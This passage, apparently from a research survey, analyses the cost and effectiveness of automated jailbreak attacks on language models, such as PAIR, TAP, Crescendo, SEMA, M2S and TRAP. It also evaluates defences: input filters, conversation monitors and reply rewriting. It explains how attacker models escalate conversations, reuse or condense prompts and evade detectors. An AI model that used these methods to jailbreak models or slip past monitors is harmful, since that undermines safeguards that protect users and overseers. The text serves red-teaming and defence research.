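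The attacker model can cost far less to run than the target. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimated the cost of an iterative single-prompt attack on GPT-4o, with Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker. Each rewrite cost about $0.0001 and each reply from the target about $0.0036, so the attacker added less than 3% to the cost of the target's replies. The estimate doesn't include the cost of a judge.

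A tester can therefore spend less on the extra calls by using small models, but only if those models do the job well. TAP's success rate fell sharply when it used GPT-3.5 as its evaluator.

Published query counts often don't show the full cost of these attacks. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) counts calls to the target and the attacker model for each successful jailbreak, but not calls to judges. By this measure, the multi-turn attacks X-Teaming and ActorBreaker needed 9.5 and 11.7 calls, while the single-turn attacks TAP and PAIR needed 26.4 and 35.3. This is evidence that multi-turn attacks aren't always more expensive. But the measure counts all calls equally, even though a call late in a conversation carries much more text than the first. Single-turn attacks also differ in tokens per query, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR used far more than several other attacks with competitive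 success rates.

### Paying for the same text again

Suppose every prompt has 50 tokens and every reply has 500. At turn t, the target receives t prompts and the t − 1 replies before them. Over T turns, the total input is

50 · T(T + 1)/2 + 500 · T(T − 1)/2 = 275T² − 225T

If each prompt is 50 tokens, each reply is 500, and the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, a ten-turn conversation requires 25,250 input tokens, while ten separate prompts require only 500. A twenty-turn conversation requires 105,500, about four times as many as ten turns.

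The lengths in this example are realistic. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that multi-turn jailbreaks written by people averaged 2,732 tokens up to and including the final request. The example conversation reaches that length at about the sixth turn, by which time the program has sent around 8,500 input tokens in total.

The fifty-fold difference in input has a much smaller effect on the bill, because the target generates 5,000 tokens either way and providers charge more for output than for input. *The Trojan Example* lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the target's side of the conversation costs about 11 cents, compared with 5 cents for ten separate prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* lists at $1.60 and $6.40, the figures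 are about 7 and 3 cents. In both cases the conversation costs a little over twice as much.

The measurements in *Transient Turn Injection* (2026) fit this arithmetic. That attack splits its goal across separate prompts with no shared history, and output made up more than 95% of its cost. In the GPT-4o example, output is 98% of the cost of the ten separate prompts but only 44% of the cost of the conversation.

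Prompt caching narrows the gap further. A provider that offers it stores its processing of the start of a request, and charges less if the next request starts the same way. Of the 25,250 input tokens, 20,250 repeat text from earlier requests. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the GPT-4o conversation costs about 7 cents instead of 11. Backtracking doesn't lose this saving, because it removes text only from the end of the history.

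Caching makes repeated text cheaper to process, but the total amount of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of turns. Providers may require a minimum length for caching or discard cached text after a few minutes, so short or slow conversations save less.

In Crescendo, only the target needs the full history, because the attacker model works from summaries and the judge receives one reply at a time.

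A long conversation history can also exceed a model's input limit. Russinovich and colleagues wanted to try 30 rounds against a defence that makes the target write out its thoughts before each answer, but the conversation would not fit within GPT-4's limit of 32,000 tokens. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so for them a long history mainly raises the price.

### Attempts that produce nothing

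If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, each success costs C/p on average. At 15 cents per attempt, a jailbreak costs an average of 30 cents if half the attempts succeed and $3 if one in twenty does.

An attempt can fail even when the target model doesn't refuse. Feng and colleagues argue that reading the target's replies can make intent drift worse, because the attacker model may follow an early deflection onto a harmless subject. They describe a conversation that sets out to learn how to break into someone's computer and ends up discussing the ethics of hacking. When they sent ActorAttack's recorded prompts to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20B, 88.3% of the final replies on AdvBench contained no refusal phrase, but a strict judge accepted only 6.5% as fulfilling the objective. A more lenient judge accepted 19.2%, so the measured share of failed attempts depends on the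 judge.

Attacker models can also fail to produce usable attacks. Feng and colleagues found that well-protected models often refuse to write attacks, while weaker models agree but don't follow the required format. They tried to train one small model as an attacker, but it refused so consistently that it learned nothing until they fixed the refusals. In *Break Me If You Can*, about 24% of the outputs were not valid JSON at first, and repairing them required more calls to another model.

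Young's study shows how much the number of calls depends on the target model. It used the same 100 objectives for every model, and the counts below include calls to the attacker model and the evaluator.

| Target | Objectives achieved | Total calls | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 893 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 4,170 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 8,658 | 206 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 13,063 | 238 |
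| GPT-oss-20B | 78 | 24,456 | 314 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 73 | 24,301 | 333 |

Vulnerable models take fewer calls to attack because the search stops at the first success. But a low call count doesn't always mean that a model is vulnerable. Kimi K2 Thinking was jailbroken least often, yet the search made only about a third as many calls against it as against GPT-oss-20B. Perhaps the search on Kimi ended sooner because the program pruned low-scoring branches. Across all ten models, the conversations that Young kept contain 7,247 of the targets' 31,208 replies. The other three-quarters belonged to branches that the search dropped.

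Whether a failed attack is wasted depends on the tester's purpose. Measuring how well a model resists requires counting the failures, because they are needed to calculate the success rate. But if the tester is collecting successful jailbreaks for a training set, they still pay to generate the failures and can't use most of them.

The usual success rate doesn't reflect any of this, and Menon and Cheng propose a measure that accounts for effort. A success on the first attempt scores 1, and each further step lowers the score by a growing amount. With their settings, however, a success that uses up the whole budget still scores at least 0.8, even though it may have taken many times as much effort as a success on the first attempt. Every failure scores 0, whether it took one query or twenty.

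### Conversations that go out of date

Russinovich and colleagues write that it is complicated to build a set of adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks for testing or training, because later turns depend on the specific model's earlier replies. They instead distribute their tool so that people can run it against each new model. This avoids relying on outdated conversations, but testers have to generate new ones every time.

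In the replay test, questions reused from attacks on other models still produced an opinion piece about an election at least 90% of the time, but they almost never worked on two difficult tasks. A stored set of questions would therefore keep working on easy objectives and fail on the difficult ones, where a developer most needs a test.

Fixed single prompts also become less effective over time. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GCG's suffixes transferred to GPT models less often than earlier papers had reported, and suspected that OpenAI's continuous updates were the reason. Young says the Tempest results apply only to the models as they were in December 2025. Conversations have the additional problem that their prompts refer to replies a new model never gave.

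Repeating the attacks to test a new model is fairly inexpensive. Young's study cost about $2,400 for 1,000 attacks, so repeating 159 objectives on one new model would cost about $380 at the same rate. Generating training data can cost more, because a developer may want thousands of successful conversations with each version of a model.

### Three cents for PAIR, three dollars for TAP

The published costs of PAIR and TAP are too low to deter an attacker, which looks like a strong objection to the claim that these attacks are costly to generate at scale. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR takes 34 seconds and $0.026 per objective, with Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target. Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP at under $3 per objective on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

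The cost of these attacks multiplies with the number of objectives, target models and exchanges. Running MT-JailBench's 159 objectives against 21 models takes 3,339 attacks. At 50 exchanges each, the most that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their generous setting, these attacks could send 166,950 prompts to the targets. The benchmark used fewer, because they report the generous setting for only four models and many attacks stop early. All 3,339 attacks would cost about $87 at PAIR's price and up to about $10,000 at TAP's.

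PAIR's cost figure also comes from an easy case, Vicuna. Assuming that failed attacks used the full allowance of 90 queries, PAIR sent an average of about 20 queries per objective to Vicuna and about 58 to GPT-4, which cost far more per query.

Both prices date from 2023 and 2024. The newer figures are as follows, with the price of each study extended to 3,339 attacks.

| Attack and source | Cost per attack | Cost of 3,339 attacks |
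|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, up to five rounds (*The Trojan Example*, 2025) | $0.0185 | $62 |
| Multi-turn, at least four turns (*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, 2025) | about $0.03 | $111 |
| Tree of conversations (Young, 2025) | $2.40 | $8,000 |

The first row is an estimate that leaves out judging, and the second leaves out computing costs for models that the researchers didn't access through a paid service. The gap between the second and third rows is still too wide to be explained by differences in what the figures include. Tempest made almost a hundred calls per attack, while the pattern attack could finish in four turns. How long an attack searches affects its cost much more than whether it uses a conversation.

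Crescendo's cost probably falls in between. The target's side of a ten-turn conversation costs 11 cents at GPT-4o's prices. If Gemini 2.5 Flash does the other four jobs in each turn, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 100 for each job, it adds about 3 cents at its listed prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. One run on each of the 3,339 combinations then costs roughly $500, and ten runs on each, as in the original experiments, cost roughly $5,000. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but readers can substitute a newer model's prices.

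A large AI company would hardly notice any of these amounts. A university group might, especially if it adds a second attack for comparison and a second judge to check the first, then repeats the tests on each new model. The attacks are therefore costly for small teams and for very large collections, but not for a single test of one model.

### The cost of human testers

Human testers are the main alternative to automated methods for attacks that adapt to replies, and they almost certainly cost more. Ha and colleagues describe human multi-turn testing as slow and costly at scale. The best-known collection, published by Li and colleagues in 2024, contains 537 successful conversations and took dozens of professional sessions.

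Ha and colleagues don't give a price per conversation, but it can be roughly estimated. If a tester takes half an hour per attempt and is paid $50 an hour, each attempt costs $25, about ten times the price of a Tempest attack. The 3,339 attempts would take one person around ten months of full-time work and cost about $83,000. The half-hour and the hourly rate are guesses, but the resulting estimate would have to be ten times too high for a human attempt to cost as little as the most expensive automated attack in the table.

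Human testers spend much of their time on work that a program does instantly. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, the documentation for a testing tool, says automated backtracking saves an enormous amount of time because testers don't have to rebuild a conversation by hand after a refusal. Promptfoo sells the tool, so it has a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible for any chat interface without an edit button.

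Automated attacks still require some human work. Russinovich and colleagues had to check replies and finish the hardest tasks by hand, and they offered a specialised mental health programme to team members who might see harmful material. It makes sense to run the program on every objective and have people work only on those it can't achieve.

### Who pays

A developer who wants to train a model against these attacks needs many different successful conversations. Young reports an average cost of $2.86 per success, so 10,000 successes would cost about $29,000. On a model as resistant as GPT-oss-20B, getting that many would take more than three million calls. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of PAIR's opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies. If the successful conversations overlapped in the same way, the developer would have to pay for more than 10,000 to get 10,000 different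 ones.

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one conversation that works. They can type the prompts and read the replies themselves, which avoids the cost of running an attacker model and judges. They don't need to know how often the attack works or whether it will still work next month.

The extra calls needed against resistant models seem unlikely to deter a person with a single aim, although Young suggests they are a practical deterrent. At Young's average of 2.5 cents per call, the 333 calls per success on GPT-oss-120B cost about $8. The same number of calls per success is a much greater burden for a tester with thousands of objectives.

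High costs also affect which tests developers run. Promptfoo calls its multi-turn attacks "relatively high cost" and recommends using them on fewer tests, choosing a cheaper provider, or switching to a simpler iterative attack. This is reasonable on a small budget, but it leaves some objectives without a multi-turn test, and an attacker may need the model to fail on only one of them.

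## Ways to make the attacks cheaper, and what they give up

Crescendo normally starts from scratch for every objective and every target. A tester can reduce the work by reusing prompts from an attack on another model, writing the whole conversation in advance, condensing a finished conversation into one prompt, or giving the attacker a memory of what has worked and failed. Most of these methods save work by reading fewer of the tested model's replies, so the main question is how much that lowers the success rate.

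### Reusing prompts on another model

Trying a finished PAIR or TAP prompt on another model takes only one reply and one verdict, but if the prompt fails, the tester has to run a new search.

Feng and colleagues measured transfer for several attacks, but not for PAIR or TAP. They kept the prompts that had succeeded on one model, sent them to another, and counted how many succeeded again. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 use attacker models trained to write single prompts. SEMA's trained attacker writes a whole conversation in advance. The Crescendo and X-Teaming prompts are recordings of earlier conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o. The table gives each attack's success rate on AdvBench, both for all its prompts and for only those that had already worked on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

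| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: all prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: worked on Qwen2.5 | GPT-4.1-mini: all prompts | GPT-4.1-mini: worked on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 77.2% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Crescendo (recorded) | 35.2% | 55.1% | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| X-Teaming (recorded) | 24.2% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 66.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 16.2% | 36.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| ADV-LLM | 63.7% | 70.1% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

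Prompts that had worked on Qwen2.5 did better than the full set in every case. Some objectives are easy on every model, and selecting successful prompts favours those objectives, so the selected prompts were not necessarily all better.

A tester could still save money by trying every prompt on a small free model first and sending only the successes to an expensive one. Of the recorded Crescendo prompts, 36.0% work on Qwen2.5, and 78.6% of those also work on GPT-4.1-mini. The tester would run 64% fewer conversations on GPT-4.1-mini but achieve about 28% of the objectives instead of 48.5%.

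For Crescendo, the Llama columns are the better test of transfer, because the attacker wrote the prompts while talking to GPT-4.1-mini. Transfer can also depend heavily on the choice of models. ADV-LLM, which was trained against a Llama model, produced prompts that carried over well from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1 but almost never to GPT-4.1-mini.

Transfer also varies by task. In the replay test by Russinovich and colleagues, questions taken from Crescendo attacks on other models still got the target model to write a blog post about an election, but almost never an extremist manifesto or a sexually explicit scene.

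The length of the original conversations may partly explain this. The quickest successes on the election post took one or two turns on every model, so those questions had few or no earlier replies to refer back to. The explicit scene took at least four turns on Gemini Pro, seven on GPT-4 and ten on Claude 3 Opus. But the manifesto took only two or three turns on the models that wrote it, and its questions didn't transfer either. The number of references to lost replies and the difficulty of the task probably both matter.

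### Training an attacker to plan without replies

SEMA's attacker model writes a script of up to seven prompts in advance, without using the target's replies. Feng and colleagues argue that this makes the search much smaller, because the attacker has to consider only possible prompts and not every combination of prompts and replies.

A short first stage of training gets the attacker to write complete scripts instead of refusing. It then learns by trial and error. It writes a group of scripts for an objective, the program plays each one against a training target, and an evaluator model scores the last reply from 0 to 1 on three qualities: how well it matches the objective, how risky it is, and how detailed it is. The reward is

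alignment × (risk + detail) / 2

Suppose the objective is the forbidden paragraph on ripe pineapples, and a script ends with a long, harmless lesson on tropical fruit. If the evaluator scores it 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, the reward is 0.05. A plain average of the three scores would be 0.37, a fairly high reward for a harmless lesson. SEMA multiplies by alignment to discourage this kind of intent drift.

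Feng and colleagues tested this by changing the reward. Removing the alignment score lowered a small attacker's average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded every reply that contained no refusal phrase, the attacker learned to send harmless questions, so the target stopped refusing but the success rate was zero.

With Llama 3.1 8B as both the attacker and the training target, SEMA averaged an 80.1% success rate on AdvBench with one attempt per objective (79.9% against Qwen2.5 3B, 77.2% against Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini). The next best attack, ADV-LLM, averaged 46.2%. SEMA had trained on four-fifths of the AdvBench objectives, but it did about as well on the remaining fifth and averaged 75.0% on HarmBench, which it had not trained on.

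The HarmBench figure depends heavily on the judge. Under a stricter judge, SEMA's average falls from 75.0% to about 49%, and the average for the recorded Crescendo prompts falls from 40.9% to about 28%. SEMA still has a clear lead on these three models.

SEMA's lead is less consistent on GPT-oss-20B, the best-protected model in the study. Under the strict judge, a SEMA attacker succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench objectives, compared with 21.2% for the recorded Crescendo prompts. On HarmBench, both succeeded on 15.1%.

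### What SEMA saves and what it loses

Once trained, SEMA's attacker wrote scripts for 159 HarmBench objectives in 25 seconds on one graphics processor. Crescendo took six minutes for the same objectives with many conversations running at once, but that time includes the replies it needs to write its prompts. SEMA's 25 seconds cover only the writing, so a tester still has to send up to seven prompts per script and wait for the answers.

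SEMA does most of its work in training. The attacker wrote 34,944 scripts in the trial-and-error stage, so the training target may have produced as many as 245,000 replies. This took eight hours on eight data-centre processors, plus $19 for the evaluator. Assuming a guessed price of $3 per processor-hour, the total is about $210. Young's Tempest attacks cost $2.40 each, so SEMA's training costs about as much as 90 of them, which is well worth it for a tester with thousands of objectives.

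With a script, the attacker loses the ability to respond to a refusal. If the target refuses the third prompt, the attacker sends the fourth as planned, with the refusal still in the history. The script also can't be shortened when the attack is going well. Feng and colleagues report that the attacker often uses all its allowed turns, even when the target would have complied earlier, and the later turns cost the most.

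A trained attacker also tends to stick mostly to one style of attack, though the style varied considerably between training runs. This repetition may limit how much extra attempts help. On AdvBench with GPT-oss-20B as the target, SEMA's success rate rose from 37.6% with one attempt to 68.7% with five and 84.2% with fifty. If each attempt had an independent 37.6% chance of success, the rate with five attempts would have been about 90%. Differences in difficulty between objectives would also produce a shortfall, so it can't be attributed to repetition alone.

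### Does SEMA show that adaptation is unnecessary?

SEMA shows that an attacker can do well without reading the replies of the model it is attacking. The attacker adapts only during training, when a training target's replies determine every reward, so SEMA doesn't show that an attacker can do well without any model's replies at all.

The choice of training target seems to matter a great deal. The same 3-billion-parameter Qwen attacker averaged 54.5% success on HarmBench after training against Llama 3.2 3B and 73.2% after training against the better-protected Llama 3.1 8B. Feng and colleagues conclude that a stronger training target produces a stronger attacker. But the attacker also wrote 28 scripts per objective in each group when it trained against the larger model, and only 8 against the smaller one, so the improvement may come from more practice. Under either explanation, the attacker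 improved through its conversations with a target.

The strategy SEMA learned also works on other models. Its success rate was slightly lower on the model it was trained against than on the other two models in the main test, which is good evidence that it learned general ways of leading a conversation and not only the weaknesses of one model.

The comparison with Crescendo is weaker evidence about the value of live replies. The Crescendo prompts were recordings, so neither attack could respond to the models under test. SEMA's attacker had also been trained for the task, while Crescendo's was an ordinary GPT-4o-mini. A direct test would compare two attackers trained on the same number of conversations and given the same number of prompts, with only one able to read the replies. The feedback test in *CoER* comes closest, but it used an attacker that had learned to rely on feedback.

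### Filling in a five-turn script

A tester can also plan conversations without training an attacker. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) wrote two fixed five-prompt patterns that begin with harmless questions and end with the forbidden request. They filled these patterns with topics from GPT-5, 1,000 on illegal activities and 500 on offensive content. Testers don't need to run an attacker model during the test, and every target receives the same prompts, which makes models easy to compare.

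They sent each script to seven models in full, then sent the last prompt alone in a new chat.

| Target | Illegal activities: last prompt alone | Illegal activities: full script | Offensive content: last prompt alone | Offensive content: full script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
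| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For requests about illegal activities, the earlier turns raised the attack's success rate on every OpenAI model tested, by up to 33 percentage points. The final prompt was the same with and without those turns, so its wording can't explain the difference. This is further evidence that context matters, even when the attacker never reads a reply.

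For offensive content, the first four turns were mostly a waste of money. The last prompt alone succeeded at least 71% of the time on all five OpenAI models, and the full script did worse on two of them. A tester can save money by trying the last prompt first.

Kumarappan and Mujoo call Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly immune to these attacks, which is true of their two patterns but not of gradual conversations in general, since Crescendo has jailbroken the same model many times. A fixed script can't try another approach when it fails, so its low success rate is weak evidence of how an adaptive attacker would do.

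The scripts are also less varied than their number might suggest. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that 98.4% of the scenarios are unique, but all 1,000 scripts on illegal activities follow the same five steps with different topics. That consistency is useful for comparing models, but a model trained on the scripts might mainly learn to recognise two patterns.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also used some feedback to develop their scripts. They tried several framings in preliminary tests and kept the ones that worked best. As with SEMA, the adaptation happened before the main test, but they did it by hand.

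### Condensing a conversation into one prompt

M2S, short for multi-turn-to-single-turn, converts a conversation that has already worked into a single message. Ha and colleagues took the attacker's prompts from each of 537 successful human conversations, left out the target's replies, and arranged the prompts in one of three layouts. Each layout follows a fixed rule, so the conversion needs no attacker model. It cut the average input by 60%, from 2,732 tokens to 1,096.

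Ha and colleagues report that the condensed prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure comes from trying all three layouts on GPT-4o and counting the best result for each conversation, while the original conversation was tried only once.

| Target | Original conversation | One layout (lowest to highest) | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
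| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Across the four models, a single layout changed the success rate by an average of only about two points. All three layouts raised the rate on Mistral 7B and lowered it on Llama 3 70B. This suggests that condensing a conversation keeps most of its effect, which is useful for a tester who wants to save money.

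Trying all three layouts also removes the saving over the original conversation, since the three condensed prompts total about 3,290 input tokens and the conversation has 2,732. The tester still saves compared with running the whole conversation live.

The condensed prompts may also produce weaker answers. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations got the top score of 1, but only 15.6% to 22.9% of the condensed prompts did. This may be because the target has to answer several questions in one reply, which leaves less room for the one that matters. On GPT-4o, one layout raised the share of top scores and the other two lowered it.

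Some tactics don't work when a multi-turn attack is converted into a single prompt. Ha and colleagues found that instructions to continue after a refusal seemed to need a real conversation, which makes sense because a single prompt contains no earlier refusal.

The larger limitation is that M2S only reduces the work of repeating an attack. People still have to find the attack through multi-turn conversations, and hold new ones when the old prompts stop working.

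### Remembering failures within a run

The methods described so far interact less with the target model. R³ still reads every reply but tries to waste fewer of them. It deletes failed turns from the target's history but keeps notes on them for the attacker. Novikova and colleagues allowed each attack up to 20 prompts per run, including the deleted ones. The table shows the share of HarmBench objectives each attack achieved within five runs.

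| Target | R³, large attacker | R³, small attacker | Crescendo, large attacker | GOAT, large attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.2% | 36.7% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8% | 17.8% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Using the small attacker model is the most promising way to save money, because with R³'s notes it did better on all three of these targets than the large attackers did without them. On GPT-4o, a single R³ run with either attacker achieved more objectives than five runs of any rival, so extra attempts can't explain R³'s lead on that model.

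The size of the lead is less certain. Crescendo did far worse in this study than in most others, and all the attacks relied on one judge. The targets were models from 2024, so the results don't show how much memory helps against newer ones.

Most of R³'s token savings came from keeping a record of failures, and using compact notes added little. In tests that removed one part of R³ at a time, the attacker used 7,570 tokens per task when it kept no record of its failures, and 6,277 when it kept the whole conversation along with the judge's explanations. The full version, with compact notes, used 6,092, about 3% fewer than keeping the whole conversation.

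Compact notes can also cause the attacker to drift from its objective. In some failed runs, the target moved the conversation to a harmless subject, and the attacker recorded that subject in its notes as the productive direction and pursued it. Novikova and colleagues suggest recording the distance from the original task, but they didn't test this.

R³ also has to make an extra model call at every turn to update its notes, and the turns it deletes still count toward the compute it uses.

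### Keeping a tree of strategies between objectives

R³ keeps no information from one run to the next. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes an attack that reuses information from earlier objectives on later ones. TAP builds a new tree of prompts for each objective and then discards it, while TRAP keeps one permanent tree of general strategies, with 164 specific strategies grouped into 11 families such as role-play and social engineering.

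For each attempt, TRAP chooses a family of strategies, then successively narrower groups within it, until it reaches a single strategy. A separate component turns that strategy into a prompt, sometimes reusing wording from an earlier success. An evaluator scores the reply, and TRAP adjusts the probability of each choice it made. The most specific choice gets the full adjustment, and broader choices get smaller ones.

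Suppose a greengrocer role-play gets the target model to write the paragraph on ripe pineapples. TRAP becomes more likely to try that kind of role-play again, and slightly more likely to try role-play of any kind. When the next objective is a recipe for pineapple cake, TRAP starts with a better guess than PAIR or TAP would.

Grouping the strategies matters because TRAP makes few attempts with each one. It sends the target at most 10 prompts per objective, or 5,200 for the 520 objectives in AdvBench, which averages about 32 per strategy. If TRAP learned about each strategy separately, it would often have too few attempts to learn anything useful.

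Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested TRAP on seven models against PAIR, TAP, FlipAttack and AutoDAN, which improves prompts by a process modelled on evolution. TRAP had the highest success rate on six of them, from 45.6% to 97.9%. Each attack used its own settings, so the comparison doesn't hold the budget fixed. TRAP's evaluator also counted a score of 7 out of 10 as a success, whereas TAP's own evaluator requires a 10. The same main evaluator scored all the attacks, but only TRAP had learned from its scores, which could favour TRAP if the evaluator makes consistent errors.

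Carrying experience forward makes the success rate harder to interpret. The result for one objective depends on which objectives came before it, so the 520 results aren't independent. A memory of earlier successes should also help more when the objectives are similar.

TRAP also gives up some of the range of possible attacks. It chooses among strategies that people have already documented, so it may be slow to find a weakness that none of them covers. It also sends only single prompts, fitting even the tree's family of multi-turn tactics into one message each, so it can't build up a conversation as Crescendo does.

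The limit of 10 prompts also excludes TRAP's calls to its attacker model, its evaluator and the system that retrieves earlier successes. Nor does it include the effort of finding the successful prompts that TRAP's memory starts with, which come from other automated attacks, public collections and manual work.

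## What response dependence means for defence

PAIR, TAP and Crescendo use the target's replies to find prompts that work, so a developer can interfere at several points in the process. Filters can change or reject a single message, monitors can check the whole conversation, a rewriter can make the replies less useful to the attacker, and further training can make the model refuse more reliably.

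### The message: filters and reminders

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and bases its output on how the target responds to most of them. GCG's suffixes tend to stop working after a few such changes, whereas an ordinary sentence still makes sense. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR's jailbreaks against SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed, and against a perplexity filter.

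| Target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The perplexity filter stopped few jailbreaks on Vicuna and GPT-4, as we would expect for prompts that read like ordinary writing, but it stopped two-thirds of those on GPT-3.5. The filter scores only the text of a prompt, so perhaps the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 read less like ordinary writing than the others.

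SmoothLLM did better, but Chao and colleagues did not run PAIR's search against it. They found the jailbreaks on undefended models and then sent the finished prompts to the defended ones. The table shows how many existing jailbreaks each defence stops, and PAIR might succeed more often if it could use the defended model's replies.

Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization add text before and after each user message to remind the model of its values and priorities. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo's automated version against GPT-4 with each defence in place, so the attacker could react to it. The defences lowered success on some of the harder tasks, such as the sexually explicit scene, but made little difference on the election and climate change articles. Giving the attack a larger budget raised its success rate again. A reminder may have little effect on Crescendo because most of its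 prompts look harmless.

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of defences on GPT-4o, using 159 HarmBench behaviours. The average below covers Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-In-The-Door and X-Teaming.

| Defence | Type | Crescendo | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| SmoothLLM | changes the prompt | 73.6% | 55.2% |
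| Llama Guard | judges single messages | 71.1% | 48.1% |
| WildGuard | judges single messages | 63.5% | 46.1% |
| QwenGuard | judges single messages | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Neural Barrier Function | monitors the conversation | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | monitors the conversation | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| D-Judge | rewrites replies | 12.0% | 8.6% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved the success of PAIR's finished prompts on GPT-4, but it lowered Crescendo's success on GPT-4o by only a tenth. Crescendo's plain questions probably still work after SmoothLLM changes a few characters, and its attacker model can write a new question if one fails.

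### The conversation: monitors that read the history

Because each message in an attack may look harmless alone, some defences judge the messages together. Neural Barrier Function tracks the state of the dialogue and tries to prevent a step into an unsafe state, while Temporal Context Awareness adds up risk from turn to turn. Both did worse than all three single-message classifiers in Gong and colleagues' test, so a monitor with access to the whole conversation can still perform poorly.

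The same detector does seem to work better when it is given the conversation history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector called JDPI on recorded conversations. The published percentages imply that 142 were harmful and 82 harmless. Given only the current message, JDPI missed 9 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 42 harmless ones. Given all the user's messages so far, it missed 6 and wrongly flagged 18. A baseline classifier caught every attack because it flagged every conversation.

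Eighteen false alarms in 82 is a rate of 22%, which would be far too high for a public chatbot. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor with JDPI's error rates would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks in a million conversations, but it would also flag about 220,000 harmless ones.

A monitor that flags a conversation as soon as any turn looks suspicious is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. If each turn independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-turn conversation has an almost 10% chance of at least one.

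*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured false alarms on about 1,000 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared online. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the attacks in their benchmark. One detector flagged 11.6% of the ordinary conversations, or 20.0% when they set its threshold on a paraphrased version of the benchmark, while two others flagged none.

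Those zeros are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. The researchers had removed conversations with known unsafe keywords, and finding no false alarms in 1,000 conversations is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. One of the two detectors also scored long harmless chats mostly on the names and other entities in them, and those scores happened to stay below the threshold.

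Some harmless conversations progress much like an attack, such as when a student asks increasingly specific questions about how fruit ripens. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes artificial examples in a benchmark of 14,038 conversations. These examples are long, change topic and grow more complex, but have no harmful aim. About 42% of the benchmark's conversations are jailbreaks, a much higher share than in real traffic, so a detector's alarms will be correct much more often on the benchmark.

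An early warning would let a provider step in before the forbidden text appears. In *PsychoPass*, the path of a conversation's first two turns predicted better than chance whether a Crescendo attack would succeed, while a classifier that judged the content did not. The signal was weak. Among conversations cut to six turns, about 30% of those the method flagged were successful attacks, compared with about 22% for random flagging. The study compared successful attacks with failed ones, so it doesn't show that the method can distinguish an attack from an ordinary chat.

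Providers can also restrict use without judging its content. Shen and colleagues mention turn limits, alarms for unusually long sessions and limits on how fast a user can send requests. A turn limit would have to be very low to stop Crescendo, which often succeeds within a few turns. Rate limits should hinder PAIR and TAP more, because they can send dozens or hundreds of prompts for one objective. Each of those prompts arrives in a new chat, so the provider would have to compare chats from the same account to detect the attack.

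### The feedback: rewriting replies to mislead the judge

D-Judge, the defence that Gong and colleagues propose, doesn't block anything. It rewrites the target's replies so that the attacker's judge gives misleading scores. It works as follows:

1. The target writes its reply as usual.
2. A small language model rewrites the reply in words that judges tend to score as more harmful.
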